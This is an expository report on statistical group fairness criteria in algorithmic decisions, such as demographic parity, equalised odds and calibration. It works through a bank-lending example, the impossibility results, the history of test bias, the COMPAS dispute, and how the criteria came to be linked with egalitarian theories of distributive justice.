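# Group fairness criteria and egalitarian distributive justice

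## What do the criteria measure, and what do egalitarians want to equalise?

Group fairness criteria are statistical conditions on systems that make predictions or decisions about people. Each criterion requires some rate to be the same in every social group. The rate might be the share of applicants who get a loan, or the share of harmless defendants who get a high-risk label. Researchers apply the criteria to lending, hiring, bail and welfare systems, mostly to look for discrimination. Egalitarian distributive justice, an older and wider subject, is the part of political philosophy that asks how a society should share out benefits and burdens among moral equals, and what place equality has in the answer. Many writers now describe the criteria as forms of egalitarian justice. Both subjects are about equality between people, but statisticians and political philosophers may want quite different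 things to be equal.

### A bank and two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank must decide whom to lend to without knowing who will repay. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give a notation for such cases. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. The bank uses what it does know, such as employment and credit history, to compute a score S between 0 and 1, meant to estimate the probability of repayment. The decision D is 1 if the bank grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. The simplest decision rule is to lend to everyone who scores above some threshold. Each applicant belongs to a group, G. The members of a protected group share a characteristic, such as race or sex, that discrimination law covers or that a history of oppression makes sensitive. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom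 Y = 1.

Prediction and decision are separate steps, though they are easy to confuse in lending, where the bank approves exactly the people it expects to repay. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, give the example of an employment agency with too few places on its support programmes. The agency has to predict who will still be out of work in six months and choose a rule for allocating the places. The prediction does not determine the rule, because the agency could favour the people with the worst prospects or those with the best.

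In a numerical example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The bank approves 48 repayers and 12 defaulters in group A, and 24 repayers and 6 defaulters in group B. Statisticians call the four-cell table of outcomes against decisions a confusion matrix.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (would repay, bank approves) | 48 | 24 |
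| False positives (would default, bank approves) | 12 | 6 |
| False negatives (would repay, bank refuses) | 12 | 16 |
| True negatives (would default, bank refuses) | 28 | 54 |

No real bank could fill in the last two rows, because it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this difficulty as "selective labels". The example stipulates which refused applicants would have repaid.

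"Positive" here only means a 1 in the notation. In lending, the positive decision is the one applicants hope for. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that forecast whether a defendant will reoffend. In that setting, a false positive is someone who is labelled high-risk but commits no further crime. A high false positive rate is bad for a group of defendants if the label brings a stricter penalty. Its effect on a group of borrowers is harder to evaluate, because more of the people who will default get loans, but the default may then damage their credit record.

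### Five criteria

Demographic parity concerns decisions alone:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

A bank that approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. The formula does not include the outcome Y. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a decision-maker could therefore meet the criterion by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched.

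Their own proposal, equalised odds, compares people who have the same outcome:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

With y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates, the share of repayers who get a loan. The rate is 80% in group A (48 out of 60) and 60% in group B (24 out of 40). With y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of defaulters who get a loan. The rate is 30% in group A (12 out of 40) and 10% in group B (6 out of 60). The bank fails on both counts, since repayers and defaulters are each less likely to get a loan in group B than in group A.

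A weaker criterion drops the second comparison and requires only equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues named it "equal opportunity", which is easily confused with equality of opportunity, the political ideal that people's prospects should not depend on circumstances such as race, sex or class of birth. Calling the criterion "equal true positive rates" avoids implying that the two are connected.

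Predictive parity reverses the order of the condition. It starts from people with the same prediction and asks how often the outcome occurs:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=B)$$

Statisticians call this quantity the positive predictive value (PPV). It is 80% in both groups, since 48 of the 60 approved applicants repay in group A and 24 of the 30 in group B, so the bank passes. The bank would fail the same test among refused applicants, because 12 of the 40 in group A would have repaid (30%), compared with 16 of the 70 in group B (23%). Chouldechova's definition of "predictive parity" covers only the positive predictions, and this report uses the term in that narrower sense.

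These criteria differ largely in their denominators. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) explains that the false positive rate divides the false positives by everyone whose true outcome is negative, while the false discovery rate divides them by everyone with a positive prediction. For group A, the first is 12 out of 40 and the second is 12 out of 60. The two rates are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly defines the false positive rate with the false discovery rate's denominator, which turns a comparison of error rates into something very close to predictive parity.

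Calibration is a condition on scores. For every score s and every group g,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = s$$

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use a strict form of calibration, which requires that in each group, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay. They argue that without this requirement, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group. Chouldechova's looser version requires only that people with the same score repay equally often in both groups, even if that rate does not match the score.

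Calibration constrains the decisions less than one might expect. Suppose the bank had given a score of 0.8 to everyone it approved, 0.3 to everyone it refused in group A, and about 0.23 to everyone it refused in group B. These scores are calibrated, and a single cut-off at 0.5 for all 200 applicants produces exactly the decisions in the table, with their unequal approval and error rates.

Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this kind "oblivious" because they depend only on how group, outcome and prediction (or score) occur together. They do not depend on why applicants want to borrow, how the bank arrived at its scores, or what difference a loan makes to an applicant's life. Mitchell and colleagues point out that evaluations built on such rates count every refusal of a creditworthy applicant as the same harm, whether the money was for an education or a vacation home.

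### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The bank achieves predictive parity and fails equalised odds, and with these base rates it could hardly have done otherwise. Chouldechova derived the reason from an identity that holds within any group, with p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

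The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN would repay, and the bank approves TPR × pN of them. For each approved person who would repay, there are (1−PPV)/PPV approved people who would default, so the product of these two quantities is the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1−p)N people who would default gives the false positive rate, which is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3 in group A and 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.1 in group B.

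If the bank raises group B's true positive rate to 80% and keeps the share of approved applicants who repay at 80%, it approves 32 repayers and 8 defaulters in that group. Group B's false positive rate is then 13%, compared with 30% in group A. To raise it to 30% as well, the bank must approve 18 defaulters along with the 32 repayers, and then only 64% of group B's approved applicants repay. The factor p/(1−p) is 1.5 in group A and 0.67 in group B. The bank's decision rule can't change this factor, so the groups must differ in at least one of the other three quantities: the true positive rate, the false positive rate or the share of approved applicants who repay.

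This argument has a small gap. If a bank approved no defaulters, its PPV would be 1 and its false positive rate 0, and the base rate would drop out of the identity. The bank could then lend to half of the repayers in each group and equalise all three quantities, while wrongly refusing the other half. A bank that makes both good and bad loans cannot equalise all three if the groups' base rates differ.

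Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can meet three fairness conditions together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration. The other two resemble equalised odds, and require that repayers have the same average score in both groups and that defaulters do too. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of repayers in it. Write x for the average score of a defaulter and y for that of a repayer. Then 40x + 60y = 60 in group A and 60x + 40y = 40 in group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the bank predicts every case perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and the bank could satisfy them by giving everybody the base rate as a score. Even meeting the three conditions approximately requires base rates that are nearly equal or prediction that is nearly perfect.

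Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration and equalised odds. A calibrated score must average 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so the averages cannot match. Under equalised odds, a bank with true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups would approve 60t + 40f people in group A and 40t + 60f in group B. These totals are equal only if t = f, which means that repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan and the prediction is useless. Demographic parity can coexist with predictive parity, at least when predictive parity is defined narrowly. The bank could approve 32 repayers and 8 defaulters in each group, but the true positive rates would then be 53% in group A and 80% in group B.

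These results apply equally to human judgement and software. They explain how both sides in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, could cite accurate figures. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they do not recommend any way of choosing between the criteria.

### What is there to distribute, and among whom?

Mathematics alone can't justify choosing one fairness criterion over another, and theories of distributive justice are an obvious place to look for reasons. Such a theory must specify what it distributes (which philosophers call the currency), how much each person should have (the pattern), and who those people are. Kuppler and colleagues call the currency the "justice metric" and the pattern the "distribution principle".

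The choice of currency can change who should get more. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagined dividing income between a disabled man and a man who gets twice as much utility, meaning happiness or the satisfaction of desires, from any given income. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total utility, gives the disabled man less because he gets less utility from it. Someone who wants the two men to have equal utility gives him more. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls measured advantage by primary goods: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. By that measure, the man's disability is no reason to give him more or less.

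Sen then supposed that the man has a jolly disposition and is as happy as anyone else despite his difficulties. Equalising happiness would now give him nothing extra, yet he still cannot get about. Sen took this to show that both currencies leave something out, and he proposed equalising basic capabilities: whether a person can move around, meet nutritional needs, find clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. He admitted that ranking bundles of capabilities was a serious problem and that the weights would vary with the culture.

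A less familiar question is who should be equal to whom. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, described a "Divided World" in which two populations do not know of each other's existence. In one version half the people are at a level of 100 and half at 200, and in another everyone is at 140. People who find the first version worse because it is unequal hold what Parfit called a telic view, that inequality is bad in itself. This view most naturally covers everyone who ever lives, so it implies that it is bad if Inca peasants were worse off than people are now. On the deontic view, inequality matters when it comes from unjust treatment, and nobody in the Divided World has treated anybody unjustly. Egalitarians also need to decide what period to compare, since a person may be badly off this year but well off over a lifetime. Parfit noted that who should come first often depends on which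 of the two is measured.

In the bank example, the currency might be the approval itself, the money, or what the money enables the borrower to do. The people might be only the 200 applicants, or they might also include those who never applied because discriminatory screening had already turned them away, which Mitchell and colleagues warn can happen.

### The main theories in brief

Kuppler and colleagues describe a version of strict egalitarianism that allocates each resource wherever it would most reduce overall inequality. Its defenders start from moral equality and argue that anyone who claims a larger share owes the others a justification that all could accept. Critics reply that it weakens incentives, ignores responsibility, and can favour levelling down, where the better off lose and nobody gains.

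Luck egalitarians answer the complaint about responsibility. They aim to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own, but they allow inequalities that come from voluntary choice or faulty conduct, according to *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), which takes this description from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. That line is hard to draw in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives the example of effort, which few people regard as luck but which may be inseparable from talent.

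Anderson herself rejected this aim. Relational egalitarians like her think equality is chiefly about the relations between people, and they oppose oppression, domination and stigma. Goods still matter to them, but according to Kuppler and colleagues, they require only that everyone have enough to take part in society as an equal, and they permit inequalities above that level.

Under Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of reaching social positions, whatever class they were born into. The principle governs the competition for positions but doesn't specify how large their rewards should be. Kuppler and colleagues state a more general form, in which everyone with the same relevant attribute has the same opportunity to receive a good. This form doesn't specify the relevant attribute, which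 for Rawls is talent and the willingness to use it.

Rawls applied another principle to the rewards. This difference principle allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. It is the best-known example of maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as it can be. Sen's lecture also describes a refinement called leximin, which compares the second-worst positions when two arrangements tie at the bottom, then the third-worst if those also tie, and so on.

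Prioritarianism, which Parfit called the Priority View, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike egalitarianism, it considers how badly off people are in absolute terms, not how they compare with others. Parfit's analogy was that people high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Under prioritarianism, unlike maximin, a large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a small one to the worse off.

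Sufficientarians care about whether everyone has enough. For Harry Frankfurt, people have enough when they can lead a life they could reasonably regard as satisfying, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On Inequality*. Others set the threshold at basic needs such as physical health and autonomy. On either view, sufficientarians are not concerned about the gap between a millionaire and a billionaire.

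Three outcomes from Parfit's lecture show how far the patterns diverge even when the currency is fixed. Everyone is at 150 in the first outcome. Half the people are at 199 and half at 200 in the second, and half are at 101 and half at 200 in the third. Someone who cared only about equality would choose the first, though everybody is better off in the second. Maximin favours the second, then the first, then the third. A prioritarian also ranks the second highest, and prefers the first to the third unless the extra weight for the worse off is very slight. A sufficientarian with a threshold of 100 has no complaint about any of them. If the threshold is 180 and outcomes are ranked by how many people reach it, the third beats the first, where nobody does. A luck egalitarian cannot rank the outcomes without knowing who chose what, and a relational egalitarian would want to know whether the people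 at 200 have power over the people at 101.

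## What were the criteria introduced to do?

American psychologists developed versions of nearly all of these criteria between 1966 and 1976 while studying aptitude tests, and computer scientists rediscovered them some forty years later. In both periods, researchers were mainly trying to detect discrimination or biased prediction. Some said much more about justice than others.

### Test bias in the 1960s and 1970s

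The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that took federal money. Critics soon asked whether the tests used by employers and universities discriminated too. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions that researchers proposed in response.

In 1966 T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service, the organisation behind the SAT college entrance test, defined bias as an error of prediction. On her definition, a test is biased if a single regression line, used to predict all students' college grades from their scores, consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for members of some group. Cleary compared SAT scores with the grades of black and white students at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher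 grades for black students than they earned. Her definition is related to calibration, since it requires the same score to correspond to the same average result in every group. It concerns the accuracy of the test and does not settle whom a college should admit.

Robert Guion, who studied hiring, came closer to a principle of fair treatment. He held that unfair discrimination occurred when people who were equally likely to succeed on the job were not equally likely to be hired. He called illegal discrimination "largely an ethical matter", but thought ethical responsibility began with technical competence.

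Robert Thorndike considered how a test is used rather than only the test itself. A college can use a test that passes Cleary's check and still turn away far more of one group's capable students than another's. In 1971 he proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. The bank in the earlier example approves 60 people in group A, where 60 would repay, and 30 in group B, where 40 would repay. The ratios are 1 and 0.75, so the bank fails Thorndike's criterion. To pass, it would have to approve 40 people in group B, though not necessarily the 40 who would repay.

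The criteria now in use soon followed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described what is now called predictive parity, though he did not recommend it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick stated equalised odds. They rejected it partly because they thought it required equal base rates, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not.

Richard Darlington had meanwhile shown how far definitions of a fair test could diverge by expressing four of them as correlations. If group membership correlates at 0.2 with later success, and test scores correlate at 0.5 with success, the four definitions differ on how strongly scores may correlate with group membership in a fair test.

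| Definition | Permitted correlation between group and score |
|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 |
| Group affects scores only through success (a relative of equalised odds) | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| No correlation at all (a relative of demographic parity) | 0 |

The first three figures converge as the test predicts success better. They move apart when the test is very poor, and if scores correlated only 0.1 with success, Cleary's definition would require an impossible correlation of 2. Darlington concluded that statistics could not settle the matter. He wanted to replace "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality", which requires someone to state openly how much predictive accuracy they would give up to admit more members of a disadvantaged group.

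John Hunter and Frank Schmidt went further in 1976 and connected the definitions to three explicit ethical positions. An unqualified individualist selects the people with the best predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including race. A qualified individualist does the same but refuses to use race. A supporter of quotas gives each group places in proportion to its numbers. Hunter and Schmidt then examined which statistical definition fit each position, and treated Thorndike's ratio as a form of quota. They made this connection four decades before the machine learning literature, but the positions are about what a selector may take into account and don't amount to a theory of how a society should share out advantages.

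Test-bias researchers also used the language of opportunity. In 1976, Richard Sawyer, Cole and a third colleague described "equal selection for equal success" as equal opportunity, almost the same name that Hardt and colleagues gave the criterion in 2016. Novick and Petersen, the test-bias researchers who said most about disadvantage, were among those who wanted to abandon group parity. They saw "high social utility in equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage", but thought that parity between groups obscured the fundamental problem, which was to find a rational basis for compensating the disadvantaged. They preferred to put a value on helping disadvantaged applicants and then maximise expected utility.

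Work on the definitions largely stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that this work had produced no agreed way of telling whether a test was fair.

### Discrimination-aware data mining

Computer scientists came to the subject through anti-discrimination law. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, notes that early researchers called their work "discrimination-aware" rather than "fair".

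Dino Pedreshi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, who introduced the approach in 2008, searched records of past decisions for rules that suggested discrimination. Suppose a bank refused 25% of all applicants from a certain city but 75% of the black applicants from that city. Adding race to the description triples the refusal rate, and the method flags the rule if this ratio exceeds a chosen limit. Deleting race from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other features, such as neighbourhood, may reveal an applicant's race. Hardt and colleagues cite the 2008 paper for this point, which they call "redundant encodings", and say that its logical rules do not easily relate to their own statistical approach.

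Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy introduced a criterion close to demographic parity in 2009. They were worried about training data that records the results of a biased process. If managers have been marking women down for years, software trained on their assessments will learn to do the same. Calders and colleagues therefore looked for an accurate classifier whose predictions were independent of the sensitive attribute, which they produced by changing some of the labels in the training data or weighting the examples differently. They had in mind cases where the recorded differences in qualifications can't be trusted, which matters for the common later objection that demographic parity overrides real differences in who is qualified.

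Michael Feldman and colleagues took their standard directly from American employment law in 2015. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, investigators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For the bank, with group B as the disadvantaged group, the 80% rule is

$$\frac{P(D=1 \mid G=B)}{P(D=1 \mid G=A)} \geq 0.8$$

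The bank's ratio is 30% to 60%, or 0.5. The bank could pass by approving 48 people in group B, whereas demographic parity would require 60. In law, failing the rule is a reason to look more closely, and an employer who fails it can still defend a test by showing that it measures ability to do the job. The Supreme Court recognised this defence in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Feldman and colleagues turned the rule of thumb into a definition that software could check, and proposed ways of altering data so that a classifier would pass. Their purpose was still to find and remove what lawyers call disparate impact, the disproportionate harm that a formally neutral procedure does to a protected group.

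### Equalised odds as a measure of discrimination

Hardt and colleagues began their 2016 paper with two objections to demographic parity. The first was that a decision-maker can meet it by accepting unqualified people from one group. This can happen without ill will, since a system with little training data on a minority may be bad at telling which of its members are qualified. The second was that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, a bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve the two groups at those different rates. Hardt and colleagues thought it hard to call this discriminatory when it matched what people would actually do.

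They credited both objections to an earlier paper by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), *Fairness Through Awareness*, which describes a more sinister version of the first. A firm might deliberately choose unqualified members of a minority to justify ignoring that minority in future. Dwork and colleagues also observed that parity for a whole group does not protect its subgroups. An advertiser could show a product equally often to both groups, but pick minority members who were likely to want it and majority members who were not.

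In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Hardt and colleagues call equalised odds "a criterion for discrimination", and in the conclusion they describe it as a way to discover and measure potential concerns that need further scrutiny. They explicitly denied that meeting the criterion proves fairness or that violating it proves unfairness. Their formal reason was that no test using only score, outcome and group can distinguish between two scenarios they constructed. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which happens to differ between the groups. The first looks like racial profiling and the second doesn't, but score, outcome and group have the same joint distribution in both.

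The phrase "equal opportunity" first appears in the text of Hardt and colleagues' paper in a quotation from a May 2016 White House report, which called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring. They then applied the phrase to borrowers, saying that people who repay should have an equal opportunity of getting the loan. They cited no philosophical theory of equal opportunity. Their fifteen references cover computer science, statistics, law and government reports, and none is a work on distributive justice.

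Much of the paper is about repairing a predictor that someone has already trained. The bank shows how this works. Its true and false positive rates are 80% and 30% in group A, and 60% and 10% in group B. The bank keeps its original predictions but adds some randomness:

- In group A, it withdraws one approval in six at random. Both rates fall by a sixth, to 67% and 25%.
- In group B, it approves one refused applicant in six at random. The true positive rate rises from 60% to 67% and the false positive rate from 10% to 25%.

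The bank now satisfies equalised odds. Unless it would rather approve or refuse everybody, this is the best it can do using only the original decisions and group membership. On average, eight repayers in group A lose their loans, while nine defaulters and about three repayers in group B gain them. With a detailed score, the bank can make a less drastic adjustment by setting a different threshold for each group. It then needs to randomise decisions only for some applicants, or for none if it requires only equal true positive rates.

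Either way, the decision-maker has to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently. From 1981 the United States Employment Service did something similar by ranking each test-taker against others of the same ethnic group. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in 1991. The same law forbade different cut-off scores by race in employment tests, so an American employer couldn't lawfully apply this sort of repair to a hiring test.

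Hardt and colleagues tried their criteria on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from lending at a given score if at least 82% of borrowers with that score avoid default, and compared its profit under several rules with the maximum it could earn.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
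| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among applicants who would not default, black applicants had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian applicants under a single threshold. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equalised odds costs the lender more than equal true positive rates because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to classify.

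The paper comes closest to a claim about distribution when it discusses who bears the consequences of error. Hardt and colleagues wrote that their approach moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected class to the decision-maker. If a lender has poor data on a minority, creditworthy members of that minority are ordinarily refused loans. With equal true positive rates, the lender instead loses money on bad loans. Hardt and colleagues defended this shift by appealing to incentives, since the lender can invest in better prediction and the applicants cannot. One could instead defend it as a matter of justice, on the ground that the lender is richer or is responsible for the poor data.

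### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, which American courts used to assess defendants, of bias against black people. Its reporters had obtained the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. They published counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

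| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated medium or high risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have been rated low. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied with a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They argued that a given rating meant much the same for both races, as the last row suggests, and that the tool was about equally accurate overall for both.

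The two sides agreed that the tool should not be biased but disagreed about how to measure bias. ProPublica compared people with the same outcome, as Cole had, while Northpointe compared people with the same rating, which is closer to Cleary's approach. Sawyer and colleagues had written that procedures based on equal treatment for equal prediction do not produce equal selection for equal success, a passage that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote as foreshadowing the dispute.

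Kleinberg and colleagues, who took no side, and Chouldechova responded with proofs implying that no imperfect tool could have satisfied both parties. Chouldechova also separated bias in prediction from disparate impact, since a tool may predict equally well for both races and still have a disparate impact if courts punish people with high ratings more harshly. She regarded fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, which suggests that she did not expect mathematics to supply the missing theory.

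### What the early citations of Rawls and Roemer were for

Some computer scientists read political philosophy in these years. Dwork and colleagues listed Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and two books by the economist John Roemer, *Equality of Opportunity* and *Theories of Distributive Justice*, among the most relevant works on fairness. They thanked Micah Altman in their acknowledgements for pointing them to key works in philosophy and economics. Moritz Hardt was one of these colleagues, so he had encountered this literature five years before he co-wrote the paper on equalised odds.

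The criterion that Dwork and colleagues proposed compares individuals. It starts from a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand, and requires that their chances of each outcome differ by no more than that:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to person x, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart under the measure d, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. What the criterion requires therefore depends almost entirely on where d comes from. Dwork and colleagues cited Rawls for the idea that this measure should be public and open to discussion, which is a principle about how a society should justify its rules. They did not derive the inequality from his account of opportunity, and their criterion does not incorporate his difference principle.

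They were even more cautious about equality of opportunity, Roemer's subject. They quoted the economist Caterina Calsamiglia, who distinguishes equality of opportunity as a general ideal from "local" problems such as designing an admissions policy, and they called their own work "decidedly local". They also quoted Peyton Young's warning that no invisible hand turns just local decisions into a just overall distribution. So one of the first papers in the field to cite theories of justice also gave a reason not to expect a fair classifier to make the overall distribution just.

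For cases where two groups differ greatly in measured qualifications, Dwork and colleagues also offered a method for imposing demographic parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible, which they called "fair affirmative action". One justification they mentioned was that measured qualifications may not reflect potential that people could not develop because they had unequal access to resources. This is an argument from equality of opportunity for a group criterion, although they attributed it to "at least one philosophy behind affirmative action" and did not develop it.

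The most direct use of Rawls was in *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), who quoted his statement of fair equality of opportunity and offered their definition of fairness as a mathematical version of it. In their model, a bank receives one applicant from each of several groups every day and can lend to only one. It does not know at first how income or education predicts repayment in each group, and it learns only from the loans it makes. The bank is fair if, with high probability, it never gives a less creditworthy applicant a better chance of the loan than a more creditworthy one. It therefore should not favour one applicant over another until it has enough evidence that the first is more creditworthy. One of their algorithms computes a range of plausible values for each applicant. It starts with the applicant whose range has the highest upper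 end, adds everyone connected to that applicant by a chain of overlapping ranges, and chooses among them at random.

Rawls's principle, though, is about people with the same talent and willingness to use it, "regardless of their initial place in the social system". Joseph and colleagues replace talent and willingness with creditworthiness. An applicant's probability of repaying depends on income, credit history and schooling, all of which a poor start in life can damage. Yet on their definition, a bank that always picks the applicant most likely to repay is perfectly fair. The definition also doesn't depend on Rawls's principle. *Fairness in Learning*, a companion paper by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), uses essentially the same condition and cites nothing by Rawls. They explained there that giving fewer loans to a less creditworthy population is not discrimination in their sense,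 so they did not require demographic parity.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) claims that most proposals for fair machine learning draw on political and moral philosophy, even if they do so naively. The papers that introduced the group criteria don't support this. Calders and colleagues started from biased data, Feldman and colleagues from employment law, and Hardt and colleagues from discrimination and a phrase in a government report. Binns more accurately writes that some seminal work refers to political philosophy in a "limited and somewhat ad-hoc way". His examples are Dwork and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues, whose main criteria compare individuals.

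Some researchers nevertheless connected group criteria with ideas of justice early on. Hunter and Schmidt matched definitions to ethical positions in 1976, and Joseph and colleagues related the 2016 criterion to Rawls barely a month after it appeared. A footnote in their Rawlsian paper describes it as a recent definition for classification problems that formalises "equality of opportunity" differently. They considered it weaker than their own formalisation because it constrains only the average treatment of equally qualified people in each group, not the treatment of each person.

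## How did the criteria come to be called egalitarian?

Researchers began to match group criteria with theories of justice in earnest in 2017. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe this work as a retroactive search for a philosophical basis for existing criteria. Researchers usually settled on some form of egalitarianism.

One of the first attempts was a 2017 survey by Pratik Gajane and Mykola Pechenizkiy, who had helped introduce a version of demographic parity in 2009. They compared definitions of fairness from machine learning with notions of justice from the social sciences. According to Kuppler and colleagues, Gajane and Pechenizkiy matched demographic parity with egalitarianism and equal true positive rates with equality of opportunity. They also collected objections to each notion of justice and argued that these limited where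 the matching criterion was suitable, so they did not treat a match as a recommendation.

### From discrimination to equality

Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued for the connection in the same year. He began with discrimination, which the earlier researchers had been trying to detect, and asked what makes it wrong.

Some views hold that discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's state of mind, such as contempt for a group or a preference for one's own. A bank's software has no such attitudes, and Binns concluded that these views generally do not transfer well to algorithms. He allowed for exceptions when the people who build a system intend a bias or negligently overlook one. If prejudiced people made the decisions in the training data, the resulting model can also be criticised on the same grounds.

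Another view is that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. An employer who rejects a smoker because smokers are less productive on average is judging that applicant by other people's behaviour. But by this standard nearly every algorithmic decision is wrong, because a model gives the same output to any two people with the same recorded attributes. Binns drew on a reply by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. If the employer used an aptitude test instead of asking about smoking, it would still be generalising, this time from test scores to job performance, and some people who did badly on the test would have done well in the job. The remaining objection is only that the employer could have used a more precise predictor, perhaps at greater cost.

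Binns found both accounts a poor fit and suggested that egalitarian norms might provide a better basis. He also suggested that "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as a "placeholder term" for several egalitarian concerns. This step is weaker than the two before it, because equality is not the only alternative to those two accounts. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, for instance, holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, a view that depends on neither hostile intent nor an objection to generalising. Binns also acknowledged that some theorists deny any important connection between discrimination and equality. He set that dispute aside because he wanted to know when algorithms are unfair, whether or not the unfairness counts as discrimination.

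### What Binns took from egalitarian theory

Binns first considered the currency of egalitarianism, meaning what should be equalized. A decision about a loan or an insurance premium mainly affects people's resources, while banning someone from an online discussion may affect their welfare or capabilities more directly. He noted that most work on fair machine learning assumes that everyone values a given decision equally. That assumption may be safe for loans and jobs, but it is doubtful for systems that recommend products or news, because people disagree about which result is best.

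Binns then borrowed the political theorist Michael Walzer's idea of separate "spheres of justice", in which different standards apply to different goods. Most people accept tests for jobs but not for voting. Even if everyone had the same opportunity to pass a voting test, the right to vote should not depend on talent or effort. Binns inferred that a criterion suitable in one sphere may be unsuitable in another. For job interviews and insurance, he proposed "equality of opportunity", which is also his name for Hardt and colleagues' criterion of equal true positive rates. For airport security checks, he proposed "equality of outcome" or "parity of impact", meaning demographic parity, even if the groups' base rates really differ.

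Binns pairs a group criterion with an egalitarian ideal only in these two places, and he gives little support for either pairing. The first relies on the criterion and the ideal sharing a name. His reason for the second is that social solidarity suffers when officials examine one group too often, which is closer to relational egalitarianism than to a view about how much each person should have.

Binns's discussion of luck concerns a system's inputs, not its rates. COMPAS did not use race, but it did use facts such as crime in a defendant's family, social circle or neighbourhood. A luck egalitarian would object to these because defendants did not choose them, whether or not they correlate with race. Binns added that people can deserve protection even from disadvantages they chose. Someone might stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it, and it would be unfair to give them a higher risk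 score for doing so. A bank could remove every unchosen attribute from its data and still fail all the group criteria, or use only unchosen attributes and pass some of them.

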